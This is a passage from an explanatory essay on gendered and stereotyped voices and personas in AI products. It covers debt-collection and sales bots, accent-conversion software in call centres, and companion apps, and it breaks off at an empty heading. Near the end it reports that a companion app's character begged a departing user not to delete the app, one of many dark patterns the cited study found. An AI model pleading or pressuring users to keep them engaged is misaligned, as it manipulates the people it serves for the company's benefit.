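Some of the disagreement comes from the tasks researchers gave their assistants. Mahmood and Huang describe earlier work in which a masculine chatbot did better at recommending practical products, such as headphones for working from home, and a feminine one did better with products bought for pleasure, such as drawing supplies. In another study, people trusted a female voice more to control a home and a male voice more to control an office. But a study in which people asked Siri for facts, sums and jokes found no gender bias in any of the three tasks.

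Even a small change in a computer's role can affect whether people judge it by the gender of its voice. Goodman recounts a 1997 experiment by Clifford Nass and colleagues in which people rated a computer that evaluated them as less friendly and less competent if it had a female voice. When the computer was a tutor, the gender of its voice made no difference to these ratings.

Researchers also measure different reactions to assistants and then compare them as if they were the same. Blakemore cites a 2020 survey in which most men and women wanted a female voice on their smart speaker, but a local accent did a lot to make a speaker credible, regardless of gender. NJIT's *Voice Assistants 'Like Us' Affect How Users Process Misinformation, Study Suggests* describes people who enjoyed an assistant more when its personality was like their own, but were also much more critical of the information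 it gave them. That assistant would suit a firm that wanted people to enjoy the product, but not one that wanted them to believe whatever it told them.

How people treat an assistant can differ from how much they like or trust it. Bazazi, Karpus and Yasseri (2025), in *AI's assigned gender affects how we interact with it*, found that people exploited AI agents labelled female more than they exploited humans with the same label. They also distrusted AI agents labelled male more than they distrusted humans labelled male. Being easy to exploit could be expensive for an assistant that negotiates prices or asks for money, though it matters little for one that sets timers.

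Using one voice to stand for a whole group is another problem. For *Exploring the Interplay Between Voice, Personality, and Gender in Human-Agent Interactions*, Hackney, Zangari and colleagues (2026) made four synthetic voices from recordings of one introverted and one extroverted speaker of each gender. Each of 388 students at an American university then listened to two voices of the same gender. The students could tell the extrovert from the introvert when the voices were female, but not when they were male.

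This is weak evidence that people listen for personality more closely in women, because each type had a single voice and the introverted man had a noticeable Southern accent, which may have affected how outgoing he seemed. Much of the research on gendered assistants has this weakness to some degree. De Cet and colleagues found a wide spread among six voices of the same supposed type, so it is hard to put much weight on a small difference between one man's voice and one woman's.

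Most experiments also last only minutes, while people may own an Alexa for years. When Hackney's students heard their second voice, their judgement of how extroverted it was depended on their impression of the first. Unease about ambiguous voices should fade over years of use, and so should the surprise that may have helped the Black sales bot, but neither experiment followed people long enough to test this.

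Culture is another source of conflict, most obviously through accents but also through word choice. Japanese has several words for "I", which suggest different genders, ages and regions. De Cet and colleagues describe an experiment that played ChatGPT's voices to Japanese listeners, who imagined a different sort of person depending on which word a voice used. The voice Juniper, for example, seemed more feminine when it avoided a gender-neutral "I", an effect that no test in English could have detected.

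Finally, products already on sale may have shaped people's preferences. Goodman suggests that people might trust young female voices because they have heard so many of them, and cites a study in which drivers with more experience of an in-car assistant trusted it more from the start. Goodman's own results give this little support, since frequent users of voice assistants trusted the four test voices no more overall than infrequent users did. But that comparison pooled male and female voices, so it could have missed a preference for the familiar kind.

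### What a firm can learn by asking

A preference test is good for finding voices that people can't stand, such as one that sounds robotic, has an accent listeners struggle with, or has a manner that grates after three sentences. It is also a reasonable guide to what people will pick from a settings menu, because the two tasks are more or less the same.

An average result can hide differences between groups. In the survey of 1,010 people that included Sam, men strongly favoured the masculine voice and women the feminine one, while between 23% and 36% of respondents had no preference. The overall winner in such a survey depends partly on how many men and women the firm recruited. A default has to suit everyone, and a bare majority for one voice doesn't show that other customers would mind it, or that the majority would mind the alternative.

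The options people are given also affect the answer. A firm that plays its customers recordings of a man and a woman reading the same script will learn which gender they prefer in that role, even if most of them care far more about accent, speed or whether the assistant understands them. If Derner and colleagues had offered a male and a female NAVI with the same brisk manner, they couldn't have discovered that friendliness made people more satisfied.

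A test that uses recorded speech from a fixed script also can't show whether a persona changes the assistant's answers, which matters more with recent products. Brennan and Cheong cite evidence that giving a language model a gender can shift its judgements even if its main outputs stay the same. Customers who choose a female persona might therefore get slightly different answers as well as a different voice.

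Neither Amazon's early tests nor a survey of preferences can show what people will buy. Zierau told Blakemore that "what people look for is what increases engagement". That may be true, but the St. Gallen experiment measured traits and trust, not how long anyone would keep using the product. To find out whether a preference is worth money, a firm needs records of sales, repayments or continued use.

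## Does a stereotyped voice bring in more money?

Companies that use phone bots can find out more easily than most whether a voice brings in more money, because every call ends in a sale, a promise to repay or neither. Two research teams in China have analysed thousands of such calls to real customers. Guo and colleagues found that female voices got more promises to repay on debt collection calls, while Jia and colleagues found that neither gender did better overall on sales calls.

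### Promises to repay a debt

Guo and colleagues compared female and male voices doing the same job by using only lines of business in which the bot had used both. There were six, at five credit card companies, and the script in each stayed the same when the voice changed. The final sample was 5,136 calls, each to a different customer who was one or two days late with a payment. About 52% of the customers promised to pay.

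A promise is a yes-or-no outcome, so the team used logistic regression, which predicts the odds of a promise. The odds are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. In simplified form, the model is:

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *α* + *β* × *female voice* + *γ* × *controls*

Here *p* is the probability of a promise, and *female voice* is 1 if the bot sounds like a woman and 0 if it sounds like a man. The controls are the customer's gender, the sum owed, the time of day, the week, the line of business and how developed the customer's city is. The estimate of *β* was 0.249, so a female voice multiplied the odds of a promise by *e*^0.249 = 1.283, an increase of 28.3%.

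A female voice raises the odds of a promise by about 28%, but the number of promises rises by less. If half of all debtors promise when the voice is male, the odds are 1 to 1. A female voice makes them 1.283 to 1, so about 56% of debtors promise (1.283 divided by 2.283), or six more for every 100 calls. The same rise in the odds adds fewer promises if nearly everyone, or hardly anyone, promises when the voice is male.

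| Promises per 100 calls, male voice | Promises per 100 calls, female voice |
|---|---|
| 10 | 12.5 |
| 30 | 35.5 |
| 50 | 56.2 |
| 70 | 75.0 |
| 90 | 92.0 |

The estimate is also imprecise. Its standard error implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly 7% to 54% for the rise in the odds. If the baseline were 50 promises per 100 calls, the gain could be about 2 to 11 promises.

The team's explanation is that a female voice makes the call less tense. They measured tension by whether the customer interrupted the bot in more than 85% of exchanges and whether the customer used any negative words. With a female voice, the odds of constant interruption were about 29% lower and the odds of negative language about 24% lower. Customers who did either were much less likely to promise. When the team added both measures to the model, the coefficient for a female voice fell from 0.249 to 0.180 and was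 no longer statistically significant. This is consistent with calmer calls being part of the reason for the extra promises.

But calmer calls may not cause the promises to pay, because someone who has already decided not to pay may interrupt and complain as a result. Guo and colleagues tried to account for this by controlling for how cooperative the customer was in the first exchange, and the link between tension and refusal held. But the customer had already heard the voice by then, so this isn't a clean measure of their mood when they picked up the phone.

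The female voice's advantage was larger on weekdays, with customers who were uncooperative from the start and, less certainly, with men, who made up about 80% of the sample. For cooperative women reached at a weekend, the estimates favour the male voice, but that difference could easily be chance. Guo and colleagues also cite a fundraising experiment in which men were more likely to donate to a female robot, while women had no preference.

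Designers and clients chose the voices rather than assigning them at random, and some clients switched voices early in a bot's deployment, when other things may also have been changing. Guo and colleagues compared calls within the same line of business, then repeated the analysis on matched calls and got mostly similar results. They accept that changes they couldn't observe might still have biased the estimate.

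The comparison is also uneven. Female voices made about three-quarters of the calls in the sample, and in the records from which the team drew it, a single voice in one line of business accounted for more than 70% of calls. Each line used between two and six voices, so one very good female voice or one very irritating male voice could produce some of the estimated gender difference. The result held when the team controlled for pitch, loudness and speaking rate, but voices can match on all three and still sound very different.

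Guo and colleagues advise firms to use female bots for tense calls and to invest in developing more female voices. They also think their result dispels the "myth" that the preference for female bots is merely a bias in the AI industry. That goes too far, because a female voice can work well even if someone picked it out of habit.

### From promises to payments

Guo and colleagues relied on client companies' assurance that promises are a good guide to repayment. *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used a Chinese online lender's records of both promises and payments. It didn't compare male and female bots, but its results suggest that borrowers are less likely to keep a promise made to a bot than one made to a person.

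In an experiment, the lender randomly assigned half of a group of late borrowers to human callers and the other half to an AI caller, with humans taking over from the AI on the sixth day after the payment was due. Borrowers could easily tell that the AI's synthetic voice was a machine's. In the first call that a borrower answered, the AI got a promise to pay about 44% of the time, 21 percentage points less often than human callers. That gap is more than three times the gender effect in Guo and colleagues' study.

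Borrowers who made a promise to a human were 25 percentage points more likely to pay that day than borrowers who spoke to a human without promising. With the AI, the difference was 13 points. If the 13-point difference also held for the calls that Guo and colleagues studied, six extra promises per 100 calls would lead to about 0.8 extra same-day payments.

This estimate is very rough because the lenders and their customers differ, and some people who promise will pay a day or two later. It could also overstate the gain, because the people who promise may be the ones who meant to pay anyway. A voice that coaxes a promise out of someone reluctant might then bring in almost no extra money.

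An early advantage can also disappear. Choi and colleagues found that borrowers paid less on the first day if the first call came on a weekend or from a less experienced employee, but these gaps mostly closed within days. A female voice might likewise bring some payments forward without changing how many people eventually pay. That would be worth something to a lender, but much less than one might expect from a 28% rise in the odds.

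However, borrowers who began with the AI had still repaid about 1% less of the missed payment a year later than those who had dealt only with humans, and they were more likely to miss later payments. A bot's gender may also have lasting effects, but a study of promises to pay can't detect them. Salient's test of five voices did count completed payments, but it couldn't separate the effect of a voice's gender from that of its tone.

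### What works in sales calls

Jia and colleagues assigned voices at random in their five experiments, so designers' preferences can't explain the results. They also studied gender, age and tone separately, whereas a menu of voices usually bundles them together. For example, a client of the debt-collection supplier who picked a "sweet and gentle" female voice was choosing a gender and a tone at once.

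Gender affected sales only in combination with tone. Even a stern tone led to more sales than a coquettish one, which doesn't fit well with the theory that customers reward warmth. Bots also did better with plain statements than with ordinary or rhetorical questions.

All these effects varied with the customer's gender, the price of the product, the type of city and whether the call came on a weekday. Jia and colleagues therefore argue that a firm should keep several voices and match them to the situation instead of looking for one best voice. Dividing the results in so many ways makes it more likely that some of the differences are due to chance, so a firm would be wise to retest a promising match before relying on it.

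The two Chinese studies both found that the effect of a voice depended on the customer's gender and the day of the week. Their results may seem to conflict partly because debtors who expect a telling-off have more use for a soothing voice than shoppers do. If the female voices in the debt calls were gentler than the male ones, tone may also explain some of the advantage that Guo and colleagues attribute to gender.

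Research on human salespeople also suggests that the best voice for selling depends on the customer. *Whispers in Your Mind* (2026) analysed more than 8,000 sales calls in China and supported the results with a randomised experiment. New customers bought more from salespeople with loud, bright voices (brightness is roughly the amount of high-frequency sound). Existing customers were more likely to buy again when the voice was loud but less bright.

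Flirtatious voices did poorly in these sales calls, but they are easy to buy. *Sexualised synthetic personas encode and amplify gendered power asymmetries through voice* (2026) took its test recordings from the library of ElevenLabs, which sells synthetic voices and advertises some of them as "flirty" or "temptress". The most popular included The midnight enchantress and, among the male voices, The velvet rogue. A voice that puts off shoppers may still suit audio fiction or a companion app, and keeping it in the library probably costs ElevenLabs very little.

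A firm may improve the results of its calls more by making a bot sound human than by making it sound female. Xu, Dai and Yan (2026), in *Identity Disclosure and Anthropomorphism in Voice Chatbot Design*, tested a bot that offered work to 11,000 truck drivers on a Chinese freight platform. Drivers' response rate fell by about 11% when the bot disclosed that it was a bot. Choi and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which disclosure at the start of the call cut a bot's success in selling loan renewals by 80%. These effects are large, but neither experiment compared disclosure with gender directly.

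### The same argument in two voices

Men and women tend to argue in different ways, so it is hard to separate the effect of a human persuader's voice from the effect of their words. To avoid this problem, researchers at Brigham Young University used AI agents in their experiment, *The Sound of Persuasion*. The agents spoke by phone with 4,300 people and tried to change their minds about a political topic. All the agents used the same prompt, and the researchers randomly assigned each person a male or female voice.

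Only female voices became less persuasive when they argued for positions that clash with gender stereotypes. Male and female voices were equally persuasive overall, so this drop must have been small, limited to a minority of conversations, or offset by gains in others.

This result gives a firm some reason to be wary of a female default. A general-purpose bot handles all sorts of requests, and some will fall outside the role people expect of a woman. If the pattern carried over to commerce, those requests would put a female voice, but not a male one, at a disadvantage. But political persuasion is very different from selling, because people can tell a caller they've changed their mind about a policy without spending any money.

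### When a woman's name loses sales

*Customer Discrimination in the Workplace* (Kelley, Lane and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in which using a female persona cost an online travel agency in sub-Saharan Africa a lot of money, although the workers behind the persona were human. They helped customers book flights and hotels through a chat window, and the agency wanted to know whether changing how they appeared to customers could improve sales.

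From January to October 2019, software gave each of six agents a new first name every working day. It picked a gender at random and then a name from a list the researchers had compiled from local school yearbooks. Customers saw the name, but the agents, who were all women, didn't. If a customer typed it, a browser plugin replaced it with "Agent" on the agent's screen. The agents therefore couldn't adjust their behaviour to the name, so any difference in sales had to start with the customers.

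The experiment covered 2,655 chats. When the agent had a male name, 7.6% of customers bought something within 48 hours, and half as many did when the agent had a female name. The value of the purchases that customers made themselves fell by 60%. The confidence interval for the drop in the share of customers who bought runs from about 1 to 6 percentage points, so the true effect could be much smaller or larger than half. All five agents for whom the team could make a separate estimate sold at least 25% less under a female name.

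Customers took more prompting to reply to agents with female names, and those who had started with a general question or asked about a price were less likely to go on to book. They weren't noticeably ruder to these agents. Harassment was rare with either kind of name, and bargaining was about equally common. The bias also appeared among customers outside Africa, where the loss of sales was at least as large.

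Customers might care less about a bot's name, especially if they know it's a machine. They would also usually hear a voice instead of reading a name, and a voice conveys much more than gender. Still, the result came from real purchases, and it was the opposite of what we would expect if customers simply found women more helpful and trustworthy.

The agency's ordinary sales records didn't show this bias. In chats with more than 7,000 customers outside the experiment, its male and female staff sold about equally well. Kelley and colleagues infer that the women were better at the job and that customers' bias cancelled out their advantage. A manager who compared the two groups' sales would have wrongly concluded that customers didn't care about an agent's gender.

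Market competition is unlikely to remove this kind of customer discrimination. The economist Gary Becker argued in 1957 that an employer who refuses to hire productive workers out of prejudice loses business to one who hires them. But when the customers are prejudiced, the firm that indulges them earns more. This is especially cheap with a bot, because the firm only has to change a name instead of replacing an employee.

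### Which voices pay, and why firms keep the others

The most convincing case for a stereotyped voice comes from the first days of debt collection, where a female voice may bring in around six more promises to pay per 100 calls and probably a smaller number of extra payments. A flirtatious voice is a poor choice for sales calls. There is little reason to expect a woman's voice to outsell a man's in general, though some firms may believe it does. A female persona can also lose a lot of money in the wrong setting, as it did at the travel agency.

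A firm might keep a female voice even if it brings in no extra money. Suppliers probably charge about the same for male and female voices, so a voice chosen out of habit can stay in use for years if it does no worse than the alternative. The only commercial reason for the voice would then be that it hasn't lost enough money for anyone to replace it.

A firm can keep using a voice that loses money if the loss is hard to detect. A common rule of thumb for an A/B test is that each version needs about 16 × *p*(1 − *p*) / *d*² observations, where *p* is the usual success rate and *d* is the difference the firm hopes to detect. If half of debtors usually promise to pay, detecting a six-point difference between two voices takes about 1,100 calls with each, and detecting a one-point difference takes 40,000 with each. At the travel agency, detecting a 10% fall in the number of customers who bought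 something would have taken nearly 40,000 chats, or about twelve years at the rate of the experiment.

A large debt collector can make enough calls to compare voices, but if its supplier reports only promises to pay, a voice can look profitable without bringing in any more money. The designer may pick a voice without ever seeing the collector's repayment records, and the collector may never hear the rejected voices.

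Matching voices to customers, as Jia and colleagues recommend, makes testing even harder. They found four conditions that changed how well a voice worked: the customer's gender, the price, the city and the day. Even with two values for each condition, there are 16 combinations. A firm with a 50% success rate would need about 36,000 calls to look for a six-percentage-point difference between two voices in each combination, and it would have to start again to test a third voice.

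## Why do call centres use AI to change workers' accents?

Some call centres now use accent conversion software, which can make an agent in Bangalore or Manila sound more North American or British during a live call. Software at the travel agency in the previous section similarly gave workers new names that only customers could see. Like Alexa's makers, who picked a voice that fitted a stereotype, companies that buy accent conversion decide how a speaker should sound by guessing what customers will respond to, but their choice removes a cue that might trigger a stereotype.

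### How the software works

TELUS Digital's *How AI-powered speech enhancement is transforming global contact centers* explains how software from its supplier, Tomato.ai, changes an agent's accent. As the agent speaks, the software encodes the sound as numbers that represent both the words and the character of the voice. A model alters only the features related to pronunciation, and a decoder turns the result back into speech for the caller. The agent's words, emotional tone and recognisable voice are supposed to stay the same.

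Accent conversion has to be fast enough for a normal conversation. Shawn Zhang, co-founder of the vendor Sanas, says in Canadian HR Reporter's *'The goal is not to erase accents'* that its software takes 200 milliseconds in almost all deployments. Sanas runs on the agent's laptop, while Tomato.ai sends the audio through the cloud.

Both companies keep their models private, but academic systems show how software can learn the task. Ideally, it would train on recordings of the same person saying the same sentence in two accents, but very few people can provide these. Nguyen, Pham and colleagues (2025), in *Streaming Non-Autoregressive Model for Accent Conversion and Pronunciation Improvement*, instead used synthetic speech for the native-sounding version. *PHONOS* (2026) describes a system that learns from artificial recordings with the speaker's own timbre and rhythm but native vowels and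 consonants. During a call, it can look ahead by only 40 milliseconds, and its total delay is at most 241 milliseconds. It reduced the measured confidence that an accent was non-native by 81%, and listeners' ratings shifted in the same direction, though a weaker accent isn't necessarily easier to understand.

PHONOS changes speakers' accents to protect their privacy, since an accent can reveal a person's first language or home region. Call-centre vendors sell a very similar process as a way to make speech clearer. People disagree about what the software is for because it can serve both purposes at once.

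The software can also make mistakes. *The AI startup erasing call center worker accents* (Chan, 2022) describes a Sanas demonstration by phone in which the speaker's Indian accent became indistinguishable from the accents of Chan's friends in Brooklyn. A few sentences later, the software stressed the wrong syllable of "technology".

### Who uses it

The largest known customer is Teleperformance, a French company that runs call centres for other businesses and has about 490,000 employees. In early 2025 it began using Sanas's software for English-speaking staff in India and planned to extend it to the Philippines, Africa and Latin America, according to *Teleperformance launches accent translation AI for Indian agents* (2025). CXM's *Sanas AI changes call centre agent voices for CX clarity* reports that Teleperformance also put $13 million into the partnership. News coverage often mentioned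 that Teleperformance works for Apple, TikTok and Samsung, but heise online's *AI helps call center employees to speak without an accent* notes that the company hadn't said which clients' calls used the software.

Other outsourcing companies have followed. Firstsource uses Sanas, and DATAMARK uses a rival product from Krisp. DATAMARK's *Accent Neutralization in BPO* repeats a trade-press report that 12 of the top 20 customer-service outsourcers have partnered with Sanas, though a partnership could range from a small pilot to use on every call.

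The Canadian telecoms company Telus attracted the most criticism, and early reports disagreed about what it had done. Its subsidiary Telus Digital, which runs call centres for Telus and other companies, had announced its deal with Tomato.ai about a year before the Globe and Mail covered it in May 2026. According to iPhone in Canada's *Telus Uses AI to Change Agent Accents. Rogers and Bell Won’t* (2026), the Globe reported that Telus was altering the voices Canadian customers heard. But in MobileSyrup's *Telus Digital using AI to mask accents of offshore workers*, a summary of the same report, union representatives said it was unclear whether the tool had reached customers.

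Telus later told Canadian HR Reporter that Telus Digital uses the software, but not currently on calls with Telus subscribers in Canada. There is no good public evidence that those subscribers have heard it. Rogers and Bell, the other two big Canadian telecoms companies, deny using such tools.

### What the companies say they gain

Call centres watch average handling time closely because they pay agents by the hour. If accent conversion cuts the average call from ten minutes to nine, a centre needs about 10% fewer agent hours for the same number of calls. But an outsourcer whose client pays by the minute would also bill for less time, so who keeps the saving depends on the contract.

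Thomas Mackenbrock, Teleperformance's deputy chief executive, said in an interview that the software increases customer satisfaction and reduces handling time (quoted in Language Log's *A new voice morphing application*). Zhang says that Sanas's clients also report more successfully closed calls, fewer transfers and fewer customers hanging up in frustration. TELUS Digital also claims lower staff turnover and more chances to sell. All these claims come from companies that sell the software or call-centre services that use it, and none includes a figure for the effect of changing accents.

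Unusually for a vendor's page, Omind's *AI Accent Conversion for Call Centers Improving Live Customer Conversations* warns that handling time may fall because of the season, a new script or a change in staffing. It advises companies to compare similar calls handled by similar agents, and not to quote a percentage improvement until they can attribute it to the software.

Background noise is another problem for before-and-after comparisons, because companies often install accent conversion and noise removal together. ICMI's *Lost in Translation* cites two university studies in which listeners trusted a message less when the audio was poor, even though the content was identical. A call centre's ratings could therefore rise after installing both, even if the accent conversion did nothing. Telus Digital's example of a bad call involves a noisy room and a poor connection, with no mention of the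 agent's accent.

The software could also pay for itself without improving calls. Telus Digital advertises that it lets companies open call centres in "previously overlooked locations" and choose from more places with low costs. A firm saves money if it can move work to where wages are lower without reducing its satisfaction scores. This seems to me the strongest commercial argument for accent conversion, because it depends less on callers responding more warmly to workers.

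### Is it clarity or prejudice?

A caller might rate a converted voice more highly because it is easier to understand, or because the caller no longer realises that the agent is Indian or Filipino. Christy Zhou Koval, who studies accent discrimination at Queen's University in Canada, told Canadian HR Reporter that both happen. People tend to treat someone with a different accent as an outsider, and a heavy accent can take more effort to follow, which may itself lower the listener's opinion of the speaker.

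*Improving Customer Service and Protecting Consumers through Onshoring* (2026), from the US telecoms regulator, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), quotes customers' complaints about customer service. One customer spent three hours failing to order a phone because of a "language barrier", and another simply didn't like speaking to customer service in foreign countries. A third complained that agents just read from a script, which changing their accents would not fix.

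In *Accentism for profit?*, the linguists Babel and Cardoso (2026) doubt that comprehension is the whole explanation. They write that decades of research have shown that how strong an accent seems is a poor guide to how well people understand it. They also ask why there is no public sign of companies using the software on Québécois or Newfoundland accents. Maura Grossman of the University of Waterloo, speaking to Global News, similarly asked whether firms would do this to an Australian or British accent. These are good reasons for suspicion, but they aren't conclusive, because Canadian callers have probably heard more Australian accents than Filipino ones, and Babel and Cardoso themselves stress that familiarity makes an accent easier to follow.

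A call centre in Manila could distinguish between the two explanations by randomly assigning calls to one of three versions, with the same agents and noise removal in each. In the third, a recorded message would tell callers where the agent was. The satisfaction scores below, out of five, are invented to show what each explanation predicts.

| Version of the call | If only clarity matters | If only nationality matters |
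|---|---|---|
| Original accent | 3.8 | 3.8 |
| Converted accent, location not mentioned | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| Converted accent, caller told the agent is in Manila | 4.2 | 3.8 |

A company would naturally compare the first two rows, but they look the same under both explanations, and only the third row differs. Real scores would probably fall between the two predictions, and the size of the drop would indicate how much of the benefit came from hiding the agent's nationality.

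Some callers who hear "Manila" might object to outsourcing without having anything against Filipinos. Adding agents in a country such as Ireland, with the same message about location, would help to separate the two attitudes. The company should also test whether callers understand the agent, for instance by checking whether they can correctly repeat an order number. Ratings alone can't show this, because a prejudiced caller may claim not to understand someone they understood.

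No vendor or call-centre operator appears to have published a test like this. Without one, a company can't know whether it is fixing a communication problem or accommodating customer discrimination. If handling time falls either way, the company has little financial reason to find out.

### What it does for the workers

Zhang says the idea for Sanas came from a friend in a call centre whose customers complained about his accent. The complaints went into his performance reviews and lowered his pay. Accent conversion could be worth having for a worker in that position, even if prejudice is the entire problem. Sanas also presents it as protection from verbal abuse, which Zhang says some agents face all day.

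Accent conversion may not always protect agents from abuse. Babel and Cardoso report that call-centre agents have already noticed customers becoming abusive when an accent seems fake, for example when the speaker's words and grammar don't match it. Accent conversion doesn't change words or grammar, so an agent could end up with a Midwestern accent and distinctly Indian phrasing.

Babel and Cardoso call the practice demeaning, and compare it to glasses with a filter that changes people's skin tone. Call centres asked workers to hide their origins long before this software existed, giving them Western-sounding names or sending them to accent training. An agent might well prefer software, which stops when the call ends, to months of training. But the software also makes it cheaper to require every worker to hide their accent, and callers who never hear an Indian accent won't get any better at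 understanding one.

There is little direct evidence of what the agents think. Telus says many have told it that the technology makes calls more positive, and Zhang says staff satisfaction usually rises after an initial period of scepticism, but both are relaying what workers told an employer or its supplier. Language Log quotes a press report in which Akhilesh Agarwal, who spent two unhappy years in a Bangalore call centre, objected to the software. In Canada, a United Steelworkers official repeated a Telus employee's story about an overseas agent who laughed while switching the Filipino accent on and off. The agent may have found the software absurd or enjoyed playing with it.

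Zhou Koval proposes letting each worker decide, since some will feel more confident with a converted accent and others will feel that they're losing part of their heritage. DATAMARK lets its agents turn the software on or off. Zhang also favours letting people opt out, but acknowledges that some clients prefer to use the software for everyone. Even where workers can choose, the choice could become less free over time if managers set targets using calls with the software on, because anyone who turned it off might look slow.

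The effect on jobs depends on where the workers live. Accent conversion could open call-centre work to capable people whom employers now reject because of their accents. However, the Philippines built its industry partly on the quality of its English speakers, and TechSpot reports concern that the software could erode that advantage. Sanas's interests also differ from the agents'. *Sanas Supervised AI for contact centers* (Foroudian, 2026) describes a newer Sanas product in which AI conducts the calls and one person supervises up to four at once. A centre that handled every call this way might need only a quarter of its agents.

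### Should callers be told?

The loudest union opposition has come from Canada. In April 2026, the Canadian Telecommunications Workers' Alliance, which represents about 32,000 people at companies including Bell, Rogers and Telus, asked a parliamentary committee for limits on AI in the industry. Roch LeBlanc of Unifor, one of its member unions, said that masking offshore agents' accents could mislead Canadians into thinking they were talking to someone in Canada. The alliance argues that the masking hides the companies' failure to hire Canadians (Reevely, 2026, *Accent-smoothing AI tools conceal customer-service outsourcing, unions allege*).

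These unions represent Canadian workers, who compete with the overseas agents for jobs. They may be right about the deception, but accent conversion could still be either good or bad for an agent in Manila.

Zhou Koval thinks callers should hear a short notice that software is processing the agent's voice, similar to the notice that a company is recording the call. Canada had no settled rule requiring this when Global News covered the dispute. Telus has promised clearer messages about its use of AI on calls, including tools that improve "voice clarity". Many customers might not understand from that phrase that an accent has changed.

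In the United States, the FCC proposed in March 2026 that telecoms companies tell customers at the start of a call if the agent is abroad, and transfer them to an American agent on request. A separate bill in Congress would require call centres to disclose the agent's location and any use of AI to talk to the customer. It isn't obvious that the AI requirement would cover a human agent with a converted accent.

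Sanas's chief executive, Sharath Narayana, opposes the FCC's plan, arguing in Smart Customer Service's *FCC Advances Contact Center Onshoring Initiative* that clear communication, not geography, resolves customers' problems. The FCC's proposed announcement would test that argument, because callers would know the agent's location before the conversation began. If they still preferred the converted accent, Sanas would have much better evidence that it was selling clarity.

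## How do companion apps sell gender and racial stereotypes?

Companion apps sell personas, which many users choose partly for their apparent gender. The apps therefore depend on the kind of cue that accent conversion removes because it might put customers off. But a persona can have a gender without relying on a stereotype. For example, an app could sell a virtual girlfriend who isn't jealous, submissive or 18.

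### How XiaoIce became a teenage girl

Microsoft launched the chatbot XiaoIce in China in May 2014. It had reached more than 660 million users by the time its developers, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2018), described it in *The Design and Implementation of XiaoIce, an Empathetic Social Chatbot*. They wanted people to form long-term emotional connections with XiaoIce, and they measured success in conversation-turns per session, or CPS:

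CPS = number of conversation turns / number of sessions

XiaoIce averaged 23, which the developers say is more than people average with each other.

Conversation-turns per session (CPS) is easy to inflate. A bot that keeps answering "I don't understand, what do you mean?" can prolong a conversation, but its users are less likely to come back. XiaoIce's developers therefore averaged CPS over one to six months of conversations with millions of people. They also gave XiaoIce skills that shorten conversations, such as booking tickets, because they expected people to trust a useful companion more.

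XiaoIce's software treats a chat as a series of decisions. At each turn it observes the state of the conversation, selects a skill or a reply, and counts the user's response as a reward. The developers looked for the choices that produced the most conversation turns per session (CPS) in the long run. This process could change what XiaoIce talked about and when it changed topics, but not the character's age or gender, which the developers chose separately.

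To design a persona for the chatbot XiaoIce on WeChat, a Chinese messaging app, its developers analysed conversations between millions of people. They labelled each person as "desired" or not, depending on whether the person's messages contained swearing, bullying or inappropriate requests. Most of the desired users were young women, so the developers made XiaoIce an 18-year-old girl who is always reliable, sympathetic and affectionate, and knows a great deal but never seems egotistical.

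The persona doesn't follow from the data. If young women made up 60% of the sample, for example, they would make up 60% of the desired users even if they swore as often as everyone else. The labels also covered only bad behaviour, so they are not evidence that young women were especially affectionate or that people would rather talk to one. The developers seem to have started with a finding about who swears least and filled in the rest from the stereotype of a sweet, modest girl.

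Engagement was part of the reasoning behind XiaoIce's teenage-girl persona, since its designers say the persona had to suit the aim of long-term emotional connection. But in explaining the choice, they don't mention comparing XiaoIce's conversation turns per session (CPS) with those of a male or an older character. Microsoft may have believed that a teenage girl would keep people talking without knowing how much difference her age and gender made.

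### What five apps show a new user

*Playing Games with My Heart* (Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026) cites figures showing that the number of companion apps grew from 16 in 2022 to 86 in 2024 and 337 by July 2025. It also cites a forecast that these apps would earn $120 million in 2025, which is only about $356,000 per app, and the biggest apps presumably earn far more than the rest. A company with so little income can't easily compete on the quality of its language model, but it can cheaply add more characters and pictures of them.

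Some apps have names that indicate the gender of the companions they mainly promote. HiWaifu's name refers to "waifu", a word fans use for a fictional woman they adore like a wife, though its app-store description also offers a "Loving Boyfriend".

In November 2025, Rauh and colleagues examined HiWaifu and four other apps. From a list of more than 130, they chose the five with the most users among those that simulate relationships and let people customise the character. On each app, one researcher followed a script while recording the screen. They signed up, created a character where the app allowed it, and explored everything that was free, then paid for a subscription and explored the rest. Two researchers independently reviewed each recording of the later stages, noting problems such as misleading prices, stereotypes and erotic content, then met to combine their notes.

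They recorded 575 problems in total, of which 55 involved stereotyping or erotica:

| App | Stereotypes about the user | Stereotyped characters | Objectification and erotica | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linky | 3 | 6 | 24 | 33 |
| Paradot | 1 | 8 | 4 | 13 |
| Nomi | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| HiWaifu | 1 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Replika | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

Linky stood out mainly for erotica. Its pictures included women with exaggerated busts and women in revealing clothes struggling to lift something heavy. It sent dozens of notifications a day, most of them suggestive. It had a skin colour called "yellow", apparently meaning Asian, and assumed by default that relationships were heterosexual. Paradot had more stereotyped characters than Linky and offered few or no body types outside conventional standards of beauty.

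These counts are only a rough guide, because one crude picture counts as much as a whole menu of narrow options. HiWaifu specialises in anime characters but has no entries for stereotyped characters, possibly because of which screens the tester happened to open.

The tester also registered as male and asked to chat with women. A female account might have been shown fewer half-dressed women and more domineering men. However, some of the stereotyped and erotic content appeared before the tester stated a preference, so the apps weren't only responding to a request.

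Paradot came closest to charging for race directly. It let users customise a character's skin and charged more for white skin tones than for any others. Rauh and colleagues treat this as racism resulting from the pursuit of revenue. The obvious commercial explanation is that Paradot expected white skin to be the most popular option and charged accordingly, in which case the prices would reflect customer discrimination. But the prices don't show how many people bought each tone, or whether Paradot looked at demand before setting them.

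Stereotypes were also a small part of how the five apps sought money and attention. Excluding erotica, the researchers recorded 23 stereotypes and 276 "dark patterns", which are designs that benefit the company at the user's expense. A typical one was a large subscribe button beside a tiny "X" to decline. When the tester said they planned to delete the app, Nomi's character begged them not to go. Tactics like these would work with almost any persona.

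The erotic content may drive some people away. The researchers searched nearly 14,000 app-store reviews for those that best matched their definition of stereotyping and erotica, and read the top 20 for each app. Of the 20 for Linky, nine were relevant complaints and three were relevant praise. One reviewer called it "by far the most predatory AI app". Unhappy customers may be more likely to write reviews, so we can't tell from these reviews whether Linky loses more users than it gains.

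### A bossy boyfriend for women

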